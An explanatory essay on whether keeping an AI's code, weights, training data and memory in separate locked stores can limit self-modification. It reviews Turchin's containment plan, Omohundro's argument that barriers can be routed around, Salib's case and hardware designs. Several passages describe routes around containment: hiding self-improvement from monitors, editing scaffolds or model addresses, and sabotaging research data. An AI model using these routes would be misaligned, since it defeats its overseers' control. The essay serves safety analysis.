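# Separating program code, source code and training data to limit self-modification by AI systems

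## Source code, executable code, weights and training data

An AI system is stored as files containing source code written by programmers, executable code for a processor, weights (very large tables of numbers), and the training data used to compute those weights. Some writers on AI safety propose keeping these files in separate stores that the system cannot reach, so that it cannot rewrite itself, and treating any attempt to read them as a warning sign. How well this could work depends on what each file does and which files a system would need to change itself.

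### An ordinary program

Take a shop that adds a fee of 50 cents to every order. A programmer writes one line in the language C:

`int total(int price) { return price + 50; }`

This is source code, the human-readable text of a program. A processor cannot run it, so another program, the compiler, translates it into executable code, which the processor can run. On a Linux computer with an Intel or AMD processor, a typical compiler turns the line into four bytes, `8D 47 32 C3` in hexadecimal. The first three add 50 to the price, and the last returns to the part of the program that called this code. The data are the prices, in this case 1200 as input and 1250 as output.

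Even a program this small has three places where someone can change its behaviour. The normal way to raise the fee to 60 is to edit the source code and recompile it. Overwriting the single byte `32`, which is hexadecimal for 50, with `3C` in the executable has the same effect, but the source code still contains 50, so anyone who inspects it will miss the change. If the program reads the fee from a settings file, as programs often do, changing that file is enough and the code stays the same.

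Some languages have no separate compiling step. Researchers write most AI code in Python, where a program called an interpreter reads the source file and carries out its instructions. The source file therefore also serves as the executable code, so a Python program with permission to write to its own folder can edit itself without a compiler.

### A language model and its parts

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote *microgpt* (2026) for teaching. It is a complete language model in a Python file of about 200 lines. The program trains a network on a list of first names and then prints invented ones.

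The list of names is the training data. The architecture is a function in the file that specifies which multiplications and additions turn the letters so far into probabilities for the next letter. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications. With 27 tokens (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name), the table sizes set in the file add up to 4,192 weights, and the program starts by setting them all to random numbers.

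Training then runs for 1,000 steps, each of which uses one name:

1. The program takes a name, say "emma", and puts the marker at both ends.
2. At each position the network computes a probability for each of the 27 tokens.
3. The program works out the loss, a measure of error: loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(actual next token), where n is the number of positions.
4. For every weight it calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little.
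5. It moves every weight a small distance downhill. In simplified form, new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over 27 tokens has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3, which is roughly where training starts. After 500 steps, the loss is down to about 2.37, according to a blog post, *microgpt demystifying llms*. The typical probability on the right letter has risen from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11, and the output has begun to look like names. No line of the file contains a spelling rule, so whatever the network has learned about names is stored in the weights.

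The same loop works at larger scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists measurements for Pythia-160M, an open model with about 160 million weights. After two training steps, its loss was 11.04, equivalent to guessing evenly among some 62,500 tokens. After 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens of text, its loss was 5.43, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 230. Between those two points, its accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test on which random guessing scores 50%, rose from 48% to 65%.

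After training, Karpathy's program generates twenty names without changing any of its 4,192 weights. For each name, it starts from the marker, computes the probabilities for the next token, draws a token at random according to them, and feeds that token back in as input. It also stores intermediate results for each letter and uses them in the calculation for later letters. These results are the network's working memory. They grow with the name, and the program deletes them when the name is finished.

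Models that people use have more parts around them. *MiniGPT* (2026) lists the parts of nanoGPT, an earlier teaching project by Karpathy: the model definition, the training loop, an evaluation routine, code that saves the weights to disk, and code that generates text. The programmer Willison describes nanochat, a small chat model also by Karpathy, which has about 561 million weights. It trains on about 24 gigabytes of text, then on 568,000 examples (mostly conversations), then on another 21,400 for fine-tuning. A separate web server connects it to its users.

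An AI agent combines a language model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends text to the model, carries out any commands in the output and puts the results into the next input. Because the scaffold consists of source code and plain-language instructions, it is the easiest part for a language model to read and rewrite.

### Karpathy's comparison, and where it breaks down

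In 2017 Karpathy proposed treating neural networks as a new kind of software. *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises his terms: "Software 1.0" is code that people write, and "Software 2.0" is neural networks, whose weights encode the instructions. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's notes on a later talk, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), Software 2.0 programmers label data, while Software 1.0 programmers maintain the infrastructure around the dataset. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy repeated that people tune the datasets rather than write Software 2.0 directly. By extension, the dataset corresponds to the source code, the weights to the compiled program, and training to the compiler.

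Comparing training data to source code helps show why somebody guarding an AI system's source code should worry about its training data too, but the comparison is misleading if taken literally. A compiler given the same source code and settings normally returns the same program, whereas the names in Karpathy's file do not by themselves determine the weights. The file starts with random weights and shuffles the names, so a different random seed would give different weights from the same list. The list also doesn't specify how many layers the network has or how long it trains. Those are set in the architecture and training code, which is source code in the traditional sense.

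No one can trace a weight in a neural network back to a single line of training data, because each training step slightly changes almost all the weights. No single weight corresponds to the line "emma", whereas the 50 in the source code of the shop's program corresponds to the `32` (50 in hexadecimal) in its executable code.

An ordinary program reads the weights and does the arithmetic, so the weights are not executable code either. To that program they are data, as prices are to the shop's program. They are hard to classify in any scheme that sorts files into code and data, because they are stored as data but determine behaviour as code does.

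Training can also resume from existing weights. The later stages of nanochat's training start with the weights learned from the 24 gigabytes of text and adjust them using far fewer examples. Anyone with the weights and a few thousand new examples can do the same without seeing the original text. Restricting access to the training data therefore does not stop someone who has the weights from changing the model.

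### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, divides self-changing software into three classes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). The first, self-modification, covers programs that alter their own code without improving, such as computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection but keep the same underlying algorithm.

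Self-improvement makes a program better at its task. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution and keep those that score best on a fixed measure. The gains tend to shrink until they stop. He illustrates this with a hypothetical optimiser, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

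In recursive self-improvement, the system also "gets better at getting better", so each version is better than the last at producing the next. Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but he does count engineering a faster type of memory.

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a shorter conference version, Yampolskiy grants that recursive improvement is a kind of improvement, and improvement a kind of modification. This reading is the practical one for designing locks, since a lock on a file stops good and bad edits alike. Self-modification in this wide sense is any change a system makes to its own code, weights or scaffold.

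He also distinguishes direct recursive improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect improvement, in which people and AI systems, or several AI systems together, produce the next version. A barrier between a system and its own files can limit direct improvement, but it does much less to limit the indirect kind, because someone else has legitimate access to the files.

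In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept", but the conference version credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it, including networks that change the procedure for changing their own weights. Whether the name applies depends largely on how large and lasting the gains must be. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) still described the full version as theoretical. The paper, from Meta, sorts self-improvement by what the system changes, which can be its weights, training data, objective, architecture or overall code. Classic training changes only the weights. Systems that set themselves new tasks also change their training data, and systems that search for better algorithms can change everything on the list except the data.

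### Three ways for a system to change itself

A system could edit the files it runs, which may be source code, executable code, the scaffold or a settings file. The edit takes effect when the computer next loads the file. Somebody could make the network in Karpathy's file bigger by changing one number near the top, the number of layers, and running the file again. Most people mean this kind of edit when they talk about a program rewriting itself.

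The system could instead have a successor trained. This leaves its own files unchanged and puts the changes into the examples, objective or architecture of a new network. Yampolskiy notes that it is odd to call this self-improvement, because the system is really trying to build a different system that is better at the same goals. Training a successor takes longer and uses far more computing power than an edit, and it may well involve people who approve the training run.

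An AI system's weights or working memory could also change while it runs. Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed during use, but researchers have built exceptions, including adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a network) and hypernetworks (networks that output the weights of another network). Working memory changes constantly. For example, adding a page of advice to a model's input changes its answers but not its stored weights. This is self-modification only in a loose sense, because the change disappears when the run ends. If the scaffold saves the page and reloads it for the next run, however, the change lasts as long as an edit to a file would.

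### The assumption behind separation

Separation rests on the assumption that a system must have access to its own code to improve it. This is close to true when the system does so by editing files. To change the shop's fee to 60 in the executable code, someone has to find the right byte and overwrite it, which requires both read and write access. Overwriting bytes without reading the code first would almost always break the program.

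The assumption is weaker for a successor, because building one depends on knowing how to build such a system, and the original files are only one source of that knowledge. *MiniGPT* rebuilds nanoGPT's core ideas in a single notebook, using nanoGPT as a design reference without copying its code. In a March 2026 comment under Karpathy's file, a user called Entrpi reported that an AI agent had written new versions of microgpt with only high-level guidance, and that the user never touched the code. This is one person's account, and the agent may have had access to the published original. Both cases also involve tiny models with public designs. Access controls can protect more when the model is large and commercial, because its developer can keep the training methods secret and a successor would also need a great deal of computing power.

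A language model's weights determine more of its behaviour than any other file, but they are columns of numbers, and neither a person nor a model can easily find an improvement by reading them. However, a copy of the weights on a different machine can be trained further there. The training code and data are readable, so a person or model trying to improve the system would learn more from them.

In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro rejected the suggestion that designers could stop self-improvement by using barriers in the operating system to deny a system access to its machine code (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). If a modification would serve the system's goals, he argues, "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve". The system might build proxy agents to carry out the changed computation on its behalf, or it might develop "an interpreted layer on top of its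 basic layer" and make its changes there, leaving its own source code alone.

Omohundro offers no experiment, and his argument concerns systems that are "truly intelligent and powerful", so a barrier might still hold against a weaker one. A present-day agent, though, does not need great intelligence to have an interpreted layer. If the scaffold lets the model save notes and instructions for later runs, the designers have already supplied such a layer, and the model can revise it without reading its own source code or changing any weights. Only experiments can show how much a system can gain this way compared with what it could gain from new weights.

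## Turchin's proposal to divide an AI into closed parts

Ten years after Omohundro's talk, Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, proposed barriers of the kind Omohundro had dismissed. His draft, *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), is mostly about how an AI could improve itself, and it covers the defences in a few lines near the end. Developers could give the system values that rule out large changes to itself, or install hidden circuit breakers that stop it at signs of danger. They could also block its access to the source code and to special knowledge about AI design. To do this, Turchin suggests using cryptography on the source code and physically separating the memory that holds the program from its working memory.

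Turchin tries to stop edits to an AI's code and design, but he allows low-level changes because a neural network cannot learn without them.

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) expands those lines into part of a containment plan modelled on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. "Treacherous turn" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when a previously cooperative AI begins to work against its operators. The plan has four levels of defence: safe design, monitoring combined with limits on self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures against an escaped AI. The division into closed parts, which Turchin calls black boxes, belongs to the second level.

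### The five blocks

Turchin compares the parts of an AI to those of a person. DNA corresponds to source code, the brain to compiled code, and conscious knowledge to working memory. Values are somewhere in the brain, and a person experiences them only as emotions. People cannot easily open or edit these parts. In a present-day computer, the corresponding parts may all be data on the same disk, so developers have to keep them apart deliberately.

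Turchin names five blocks and various ways to close them. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in a language model and is not part of his proposal.

| Block | How Turchin would close it | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Cold storage in a separate location; read-only memory for the most important part; cryptography | The architecture, the training code and the scaffold |
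| Compiled code | A memory apart from the one the system works in; a trained network that nothing can modify | The program that runs the network, and the weights |
| Working memory | Separation from the compiled code; a reset between tasks | The input text and the intermediate results |
| Value function (the part that scores outcomes and so sets what the system pursues) | A read-only carrier, physically apart from the rest | No separate part |
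| Knowledge of how to improve AI | Secrecy; a blacklist of sources such as literature on AI theory | Mostly the weights, which absorbed it from training text |

Blocks that have to exchange information would do so through fixed, supervised protocols, with no direct access to each other's internal processes. For example, the planning part of a system might send a plan to the value function and get back a score without seeing the formula behind it.

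These measures block different kinds of access. Cold storage stops both reading and writing. A read-only chip stops writing, but any program that can address it can still read its contents. Encryption makes a file useless to a reader without the key, and access rights can block reading, writing or both. Turchin does not sort his measures this way, but the difference matters because copying a system takes only read access, whereas editing it usually takes both read and write access.

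He adds that an AI without access to its own code cannot copy itself onto the internet. This may be the most secure of the benefits he claims, because an exact copy of a trained network requires its exact weights, which an AI cannot work out from general knowledge. That knowledge might, however, be enough to build an improved network.

The scheme fits a program with distinct modules better than it fits a neural network. In a language model, much of the compiled code, whatever serves as a value function, and the knowledge of how to improve AI are all stored in the same file of weights. Developers can make the whole file read-only, but they cannot extract the values and store them elsewhere. Turchin acknowledges part of this problem in an appendix, where he gives the example of a network trained to recognise cats, whose goal has no explicit location in any single part of the network.

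Turchin's five blocks do not include training data. He remarks that modern neural networks improve by learning, whereas the AI he has in mind rewrites its own code. Leaving out training data is a serious gap for modern systems, because further training can change them.

### Why secret self-improvement would be hard

Turchin argues for closing these parts on the grounds that a confined AI that is not yet superintelligent has to both improve itself and hide the changes from the people watching it. In his view, these tasks conflict because the most effective methods of improvement are the hardest to hide.

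Turchin distinguishes two styles of improvement. Evolutionary improvement consists of learning and small, low-level changes, and is slower and safer. Revolutionary improvement offers the biggest gains but requires editing the source code directly. In the 2018 draft, Turchin explains that a program may crash if it overwrites the lines the processor is executing, so an AI would edit a copy of its code and then restart. It could also start the new version on a second computer, as a "child", and keep running as the "parent" to test it. An observer could notice the restart or the second copy. Turchin later estimated that an AI that built a model of itself would more than double its use of computing power.

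Testing adds to the work. The chess programmer Sergey Markov told Turchin that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. Even 10,000 games are too few for a reliable result, because a score of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from even, and two equally good programs would give the new version a lead at least that large about one time in six. If no games are drawn, reaching two standard deviations takes 40,000 games. A general AI would have many more abilities to test, and for most of them it would have no clear way to tell a win from a loss.

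Separation makes each of these steps longer. The system has to find the code, obtain a key or a permission, and move the contents somewhere it can work on them. If program and data sit in physically separate memories, Turchin thinks that a very dedicated AI might still find a way to move data between them, but only with "visible and slow effort". Each extra step gives a monitor another chance to catch the AI, and Turchin lists attempts to read the source code among the events that should set off an alarm. The barrier therefore only has to hold until somebody notices the attempt.

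This is a reasonable argument about editing, but Turchin offers no experiment to support it. It also depends on how much normal activity could mask the suspicious activity. Doubled computing use would stand out on a machine where the AI answers one question at a time, but a few thousand extra test runs might look normal on a machine where the AI writes and tests software for its users all day.

### How far Turchin thinks it would hold

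Turchin says that none of the measures is completely reliable and that none could contain a superintelligent system. He hopes that together they might stop a roughly human-level AI from improving itself into something more dangerous. He suggests that an AI equal to about ten people working together would be safe and useful, a figure he calls an "intuitive bet". He estimates that an AI equal to more than 1,000 people could break most of the defences he lists.

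In the 2018 draft, Turchin considers how a confined AI could still improve itself. Upgrading its hardware and running parallel copies would be difficult, and so would rewriting its code if the designers had separated it from working memory. The AI could still learn, have new ideas and form rules about how to use its own rules, as Eurisko, an early self-optimising program, did. He guesses that learning and such higher-level rules could make the AI 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent and let it escape confinement. By his own figures, an AI that started at the level of one person could reach the danger line without changing its source code.

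Both numbers are guesses, and "1,000 times more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. The inconsistency still matters because elsewhere in the draft he says an AI needs access to its own source code to start improving itself. If that were true, locking the source code would be enough to prevent self-improvement. But the routes he lists for a confined AI show that the condition applies only to the revolutionary style. In 2021 he allows for such a route under the heading of a high-speed failure, in which a confined AI finds one effective new rule of behaviour and gains capability very quickly with no change to its code or hardware.

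Turchin also calls separation a local measure, because it does nothing about a team that runs its AI without it. He thinks the full containment plan might take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and he does not think anyone is very likely to build it. He also limits the plan to a single program on a single computer, so most of it does not apply to an AI that is spread across many machines or has people helping it.

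### Multiplying the layers

Since each barrier is weak, the case for the plan depends on how the barriers combine. Turchin borrows a calculation from reactor safety. If four layers of defence each fail with probability 0.1, and they fail independently, the probability that all four fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculates that a system with this chance of a disastrous error per use has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one, which might be enough if people use the system only for their hardest questions.

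Everything here depends on the layers being independent. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability that some single cause defeats all four. It might be an administrator's password that opens every store, or a flaw in the operating system that enforces all the access rights. The total is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.050095

The risk is now about 500 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Ten more layers would not bring the total below 0.05. Developers would do better to give the stores different administrators and put them on different kinds of machines.

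The reactor accidents that Turchin describes show how layers of defence can fail together. At Chernobyl, by his account, the reactor lacked a self-limiting design and a containment building, and the emergency generators were off. These defences were supposed to be separate, but the same organisations designed and ran the plant. At Fukushima, the spent fuel pools were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too.

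With an AI, the shared cause could be the system's own ability. Turchin reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to multiplying many small probabilities in this way. Turchin suggests this may be because an agent with enough "optimization power" will get through every stage or find a way around them all. If developers have underestimated the system, they have probably done so at every layer.

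For the whole plan, Turchin assumes that each measure fails with probability 0.9 rather than 0.1. He counts about 30 measures, so the probability that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. Adding the same shared cause of failure more than doubles this, to about 0.09.

The arithmetic may not suit the five blocks, because it assumes that an intruder has to get through every layer, and reaching a single store is sometimes enough. If reaching any one of four stores would let a system improve itself, and each lock fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Which calculation applies depends on the route. To change an ordinary program through its source code, a system needs the source code, a compiler and permission to replace the executable, so the locks work as layers. But a system that can overwrite one byte of the executable doesn't need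 the source code, as with the shop's 50-cent fee.

### Published designs and unreadable code

The fifth block, knowledge of how to improve AI, is the hardest to close. Turchin concedes that much of it is on the internet, and adds that a culture of openness has made the most sophisticated algorithms freely available. A language model trained on web text has probably learned much of this before anyone restricts its access. Blacklisting papers and websites during use does not remove what is already in the weights. Developers could filter such material out of the training data, but this would make the model somewhat less useful for programming.

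Secrecy can still protect unpublished methods, such as the exact mix of training data or a technique that makes training more stable, but it does little to protect a system built with published methods.

Turchin also suggests protecting the code by making it hard to understand. Different parts of the program could protect each other cryptographically, so that reading the code gives no insight into how it works. He calls this "intentional messiness" and admits that it conflicts with the idea that a safe AI should be very transparent. He also proposes leaving bugs in the source code that don't harm the compiled program but take effect if an AI tries to improve the source. The developers would need to remember where the bugs are, because they have to maintain the same source code.

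To catch a treacherous turn, Turchin wants an AI whose reasoning outside observers can read, with its subgoals laid out as a tree in which any idea of self-improvement would be visible. He counts both obscurity and readability among the measures whose failure probabilities he multiplies together, although increasing one may reduce the other.

Of the two ways of hiding code, only scrambling the running program conflicts with transparency, because it hides the program from everyone, including the people who have to check it. If developers instead encrypt a stored source file, they can still read it with their key. Neural networks are already scrambled in this sense, for people and AI systems alike, and tools that help researchers understand a network would also help an AI that obtained them.

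### What a system needs to edit itself without its code

A theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) helps to show what a system loses when it cannot read its own code. The paper defines an ability called complete directed self-modification. A program has this ability if it can work out and carry out an edit that writes any given text into any given region of its own source and leaves the rest unchanged. The edited program must keep the same ability.

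They make two assumptions. The program is self-contained, which means that nobody outside supplies it with its code or any part of it. Its changes are also directed, which means that it computes each edit itself, so random damage and edits by other people do not count. They then prove that any finite program with this ability must contain the means to produce a full description of itself. The proof goes roughly as follows:

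1. Take the edit that changes nothing. In their model a program modifies itself by writing out a complete successor, so for this edit it has to write out its own entire source, symbol by symbol.
2. Nobody outside supplies the source, so the program has to produce it from what it already contains.
3. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole.
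4. The program must therefore store a description in some other form, along with machinery that expands it into the full source.

The last step sounds paradoxical, but programmers have written such programs for decades and call them quines. This is one in Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The quoted text is a template of the program with a gap marked `%r`. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, so the program prints an exact copy of the line above without opening its own file.

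A system whose files are locked can therefore still know its own code, but only if the designers built in a description or someone gives it the code. Otherwise, it cannot make arbitrary edits to itself in this sense. The theorem supports Turchin on this point, because closing the files removes information that a large language model would have great trouble replacing. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and printing them at 100 a second would take about 55 years. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can access or control their own weights.

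The protection ends as soon as somebody gives the system its own code. If an operator gives a model its own weights, the assumption of self-containment fails, and the system doesn't need an internal description of itself. The same happens, at least for the scaffold, when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the program that runs it.

The theorem is also limited in scope because its first step relies on a model in which every change produces a whole new program. On an ordinary computer, a system with write access can replace one line of a file without printing the rest. The definition also requires the ability to make every possible edit anywhere in the source, but a system may need only one good edit to improve.

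Building a successor avoids the problem altogether. In a remark on their model, the researchers note that a program can install any new core in a single step that outputs a fixed text. The program has to contain the text of its successor, but it needs no description of itself. An AI that knows the published methods could write the training code for a new network without looking at its own training code.

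The AI would still need the computing power to train that network, so limits on hardware would restrict it more than locks on the source code, which do little here. Turchin suggests one such limit, which is to run an AI on a machine that it fills completely, so that it has no spare capacity for a second version.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program able to modify itself completely can rewrite any safety rule in its own source, along with the code that enforces the rule. A limit that must hold unconditionally therefore has to be stored outside everything the program can write to. Turchin's read-only carrier for the value function meets that requirement as long as the system cannot stop consulting it.

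### Whether an AI would want a better version of itself

The scheme assumes that a capable AI would try to improve itself if it could. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, questions this assumption. He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear an AI more capable than they are also apply to an AI considering whether to build one more capable than itself. He uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

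Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and trains a more capable successor. If it gives the successor a copy of its goal, and that goal counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel. It could instead give both systems a single shared objective that uses the same stored number. Salib argues that this fails too, because a trained system often learns a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in settings with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

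Similarly, the paper-clip AI might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective comes to value casting it. The first AI would then see its successor as a dangerous failure. It also could not copy its actual goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it cannot interpret.

Salib thinks an AI's response to this danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could build a successor, and would hold off until it had solved alignment. He cites GPT-4 as evidence, since it could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. He predicts that progress will stall at about human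 level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Turchin had made a related calculation in 2018. Let p₁ be the chance that an AI could take over as it is, p₂ its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ the chance that it survives the improvement. A risk-neutral AI that aims to take over will leave itself unchanged if p₁ > p₂ × p₃. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.3, improvement would triple its chances if it survived, but the product is only 0.27, so it does better unchanged. He concludes that an AI would prefer slow changes and would risk drastic ones only under threat of termination. A confined AI that expects its operators to shut it down may be under that threat, so confinement could itself give it a reason to risk drastic changes.

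Salib's argument is persuasive for an AI that pursues its own goals and thinks ahead, but it applies much less to systems that change themselves because somebody asked them to. He excludes from his argument tools that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. He treats faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement. The agents in the survey by Zhang and colleagues that rewrite their own scaffolds do so because their designers built them to, regardless of whether they would want to. An AI that saves a page of advice for its next run is not creating a rival.

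Even if he is right, developers would still have a reason to keep their files closed. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to more capable successors might try to stop people from building them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that lead researchers to dead ends. An AI with no interest in improving itself could therefore still have a motive to get into the training files, and it would need write access to sabotage them.

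## Computers that keep program and data in separate memories

As one way to protect an AI's compiled code, Turchin suggests running the AI on a computer that keeps programs and data in separate memories. Nearly all computers keep both in one memory, but engineers have built machines of both kinds since the 1940s, so the effects of separate memories are well known.

### Shared and separate memories

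The usual design, the von Neumann architecture, is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in a 1945 report on a planned computer. Its memory is a row of numbered slots, any of which can hold part of a program or a piece of data. The alternative, the Harvard architecture, has one memory for the program and another for the data, each with its own numbering. It is named after the Harvard Mark I, a 1944 machine that read its instructions from punched paper tape and kept its numbers in mechanical counters.

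The four bytes of the shop's program, with its fee of 50 cents, would sit in the two designs roughly like this:

| Slot | Von Neumann: the only memory | Harvard: program memory | Harvard: data memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `8D` | `8D` | price: 1200 |
| 1 | `47` | `47` | total: 1250 |
| 2 | `32` (the fee, 50) | `32` (the fee, 50) | empty |
| 3 | `C3` | `C3` | empty |
| 4 | price: 1200 | empty | empty |
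| 5 | total: 1250 | empty | empty |

Suppose a program on each machine runs the instruction "write 60 to slot 2". On the von Neumann machine, this changes the fee inside the program, and the next customer pays 60 cents. On the Harvard machine, ordinary write instructions reach only the data memory, so the 60 goes into an empty slot there and the fee stays at 50. An instruction to read slot 2 would return the fee only on the von Neumann machine.

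This is why Turchin prefers the Harvard design. He notes that a program on a von Neumann machine could in theory read itself as data and immediately change itself, although programs rarely do so in practice. He adds that an ordinary computer could emulate a Harvard machine. Software would then enforce the boundary instead of wiring, so a bug could breach it. He thinks the design is less useful for stopping an AI from escaping to another computer, because any general-purpose computer can in principle run what another one runs.

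Real Harvard machines also let programs access program memory as data. The ATmega328P, the processor on many Arduino hobby boards, stores its program and data in separate memories, but it has one instruction that reads program memory and another that rewrites it. The rewriting instruction works only when run from a reserved part of program memory. Manufacturers want this ability so that they can fix bugs in devices they have already sold, but anyone who gains control of it can replace the program.

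A Harvard machine running a language model would normally protect only the small program that does the arithmetic. The model's weights count as data, so they would stay in writable memory, next to the user's text. The protection Turchin has in mind would require locking the weights as well.

### Memory that is writable or executable

Ordinary computers adopted part of the Harvard idea in the early 2000s. An operating system divides memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and gives each page permissions. Under a rule known as non-executable memory, a page may be writable or executable, but not both at once. A program therefore cannot overwrite the pages that hold its code. It can write to the pages that hold its data, but the processor will not run them, and the operating system normally shuts down a program that tries to.

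OpenBSD, a free operating system focused on security, introduced the rule on some types of computer in May 2003. AMD began selling processors with a permission bit for it in the same year. Intel followed in 2004, and Microsoft added support in an update to Windows XP that August.

Making data pages non-executable blocked code injection. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name and does not check the input's length. An attacker can send a longer input that contains machine instructions. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the stored address where the processor will continue, and the attacker makes that address point to the new instructions. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in November 1988, infected some machines this way. When data pages are non-executable, the attacker can still overwrite the memory, but the processor will not run the injected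 instructions.

Attackers then began using code that was already present. Large programs contain instructions for opening files and starting other programs, so blocking new code may not stop an attacker who controls the order in which those instructions run. Further defences have made such attacks harder, but they still happen.

The rule does even less to stop an AI agent from rewriting its scaffold. If the scaffold is written in Python, only the interpreter is in executable pages, and an agent could replace every line of the scaffold without breaking the rule.

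### A language model etched into a chip

Turchin suggests hard-coding a trained neural network so that nothing can modify it. In February 2026, the Toronto start-up Taalas announced HC1, a chip that does this for most of a language model. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly downloadable Meta model with about 8 billion weights. Taalas did this for speed and cost, and did not mention safety. Conventional chips spend much of their time moving weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and building the weights into those circuits avoids this transfer.

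The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes Taalas's chip design as far as the company would disclose it. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip. SRAM, a fast writable memory beside the ROM, holds the intermediate results for the text so far and any adapters, so users can still give the model new text and fine-tune it to some extent. To install a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers in the chip's design and has TSMC make new chips. Taalas says it takes two months to go from receiving the weights to having working cards.

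In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, claims that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user. He says this is nearly ten times faster than the best existing systems, and that the hardware costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas itself tested its own chip and the newest Nvidia chip in the comparison. Bajic concedes that the model's answers are somewhat worse than on conventional chips, because Taalas compressed each weight to 3 or 6 bits.

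HC1 holds a small model by current standards. Taalas expects each of its next-generation chips to hold 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would need 50. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

Mask ROM is about as strong a barrier to overwriting weights as there can be, because no password or software bug lets a program change the metal in a chip. To get different weights in HC1, an AI would have to get a factory to make a new chip, the kind of slow and visible effort that Turchin hopes to force.

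An agent could get around this protection without altering the metal. Its scaffold sends text to a model at a network address, and the agent could switch to a different model by editing the line that sets this address. It could also load an adapter if it has permission to write to the SRAM. Since the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, anyone with a suitable computer can also train a modified copy.

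Hard-wiring also has a safety drawback, because developers who discover a dangerous flaw in the model can't correct the weights either. They would have to patch its behaviour with an adapter or filter its output until new chips arrive, and if many of the old chips were in use, they might be tempted not to replace them.

### One fixed program that does two jobs

A settings file can change the shop's fee, but data can also give a program an entirely different job. This short Python function is an interpreter for a language with three operations:

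```
def run(steps, x):
    for op, n in steps:
        if op == "add": x = x + n
        if op == "multiply": x = x * n
        if op == "divide": x = x // n
    return x
```

Suppose an engineer burns it into read-only memory, and the list called `steps` sits in writable memory. The shop's list has a single step:

`[("add", 50)]`

With a price of 1200, the function returns 1250. Now somebody replaces the list with this one:

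`[("multiply", 9), ("divide", 5), ("add", 32)]`

Given 20, the function computes 180, then 36, then 68. It no longer calculates a fee and now converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The code in read-only memory is the same in both cases. Turchin suggests a subprogram that turns the AI off if a checksum of its code is wrong, but here the checksum would be correct both times.

The processor treats the list as data, although whoever writes the list is writing a program. Omohundro meant this kind of layer when he argued that a system could make its changes on top of its locked code. If the interpreter had a fourth operation that wrote numbers into `steps`, a list could change itself while it ran.

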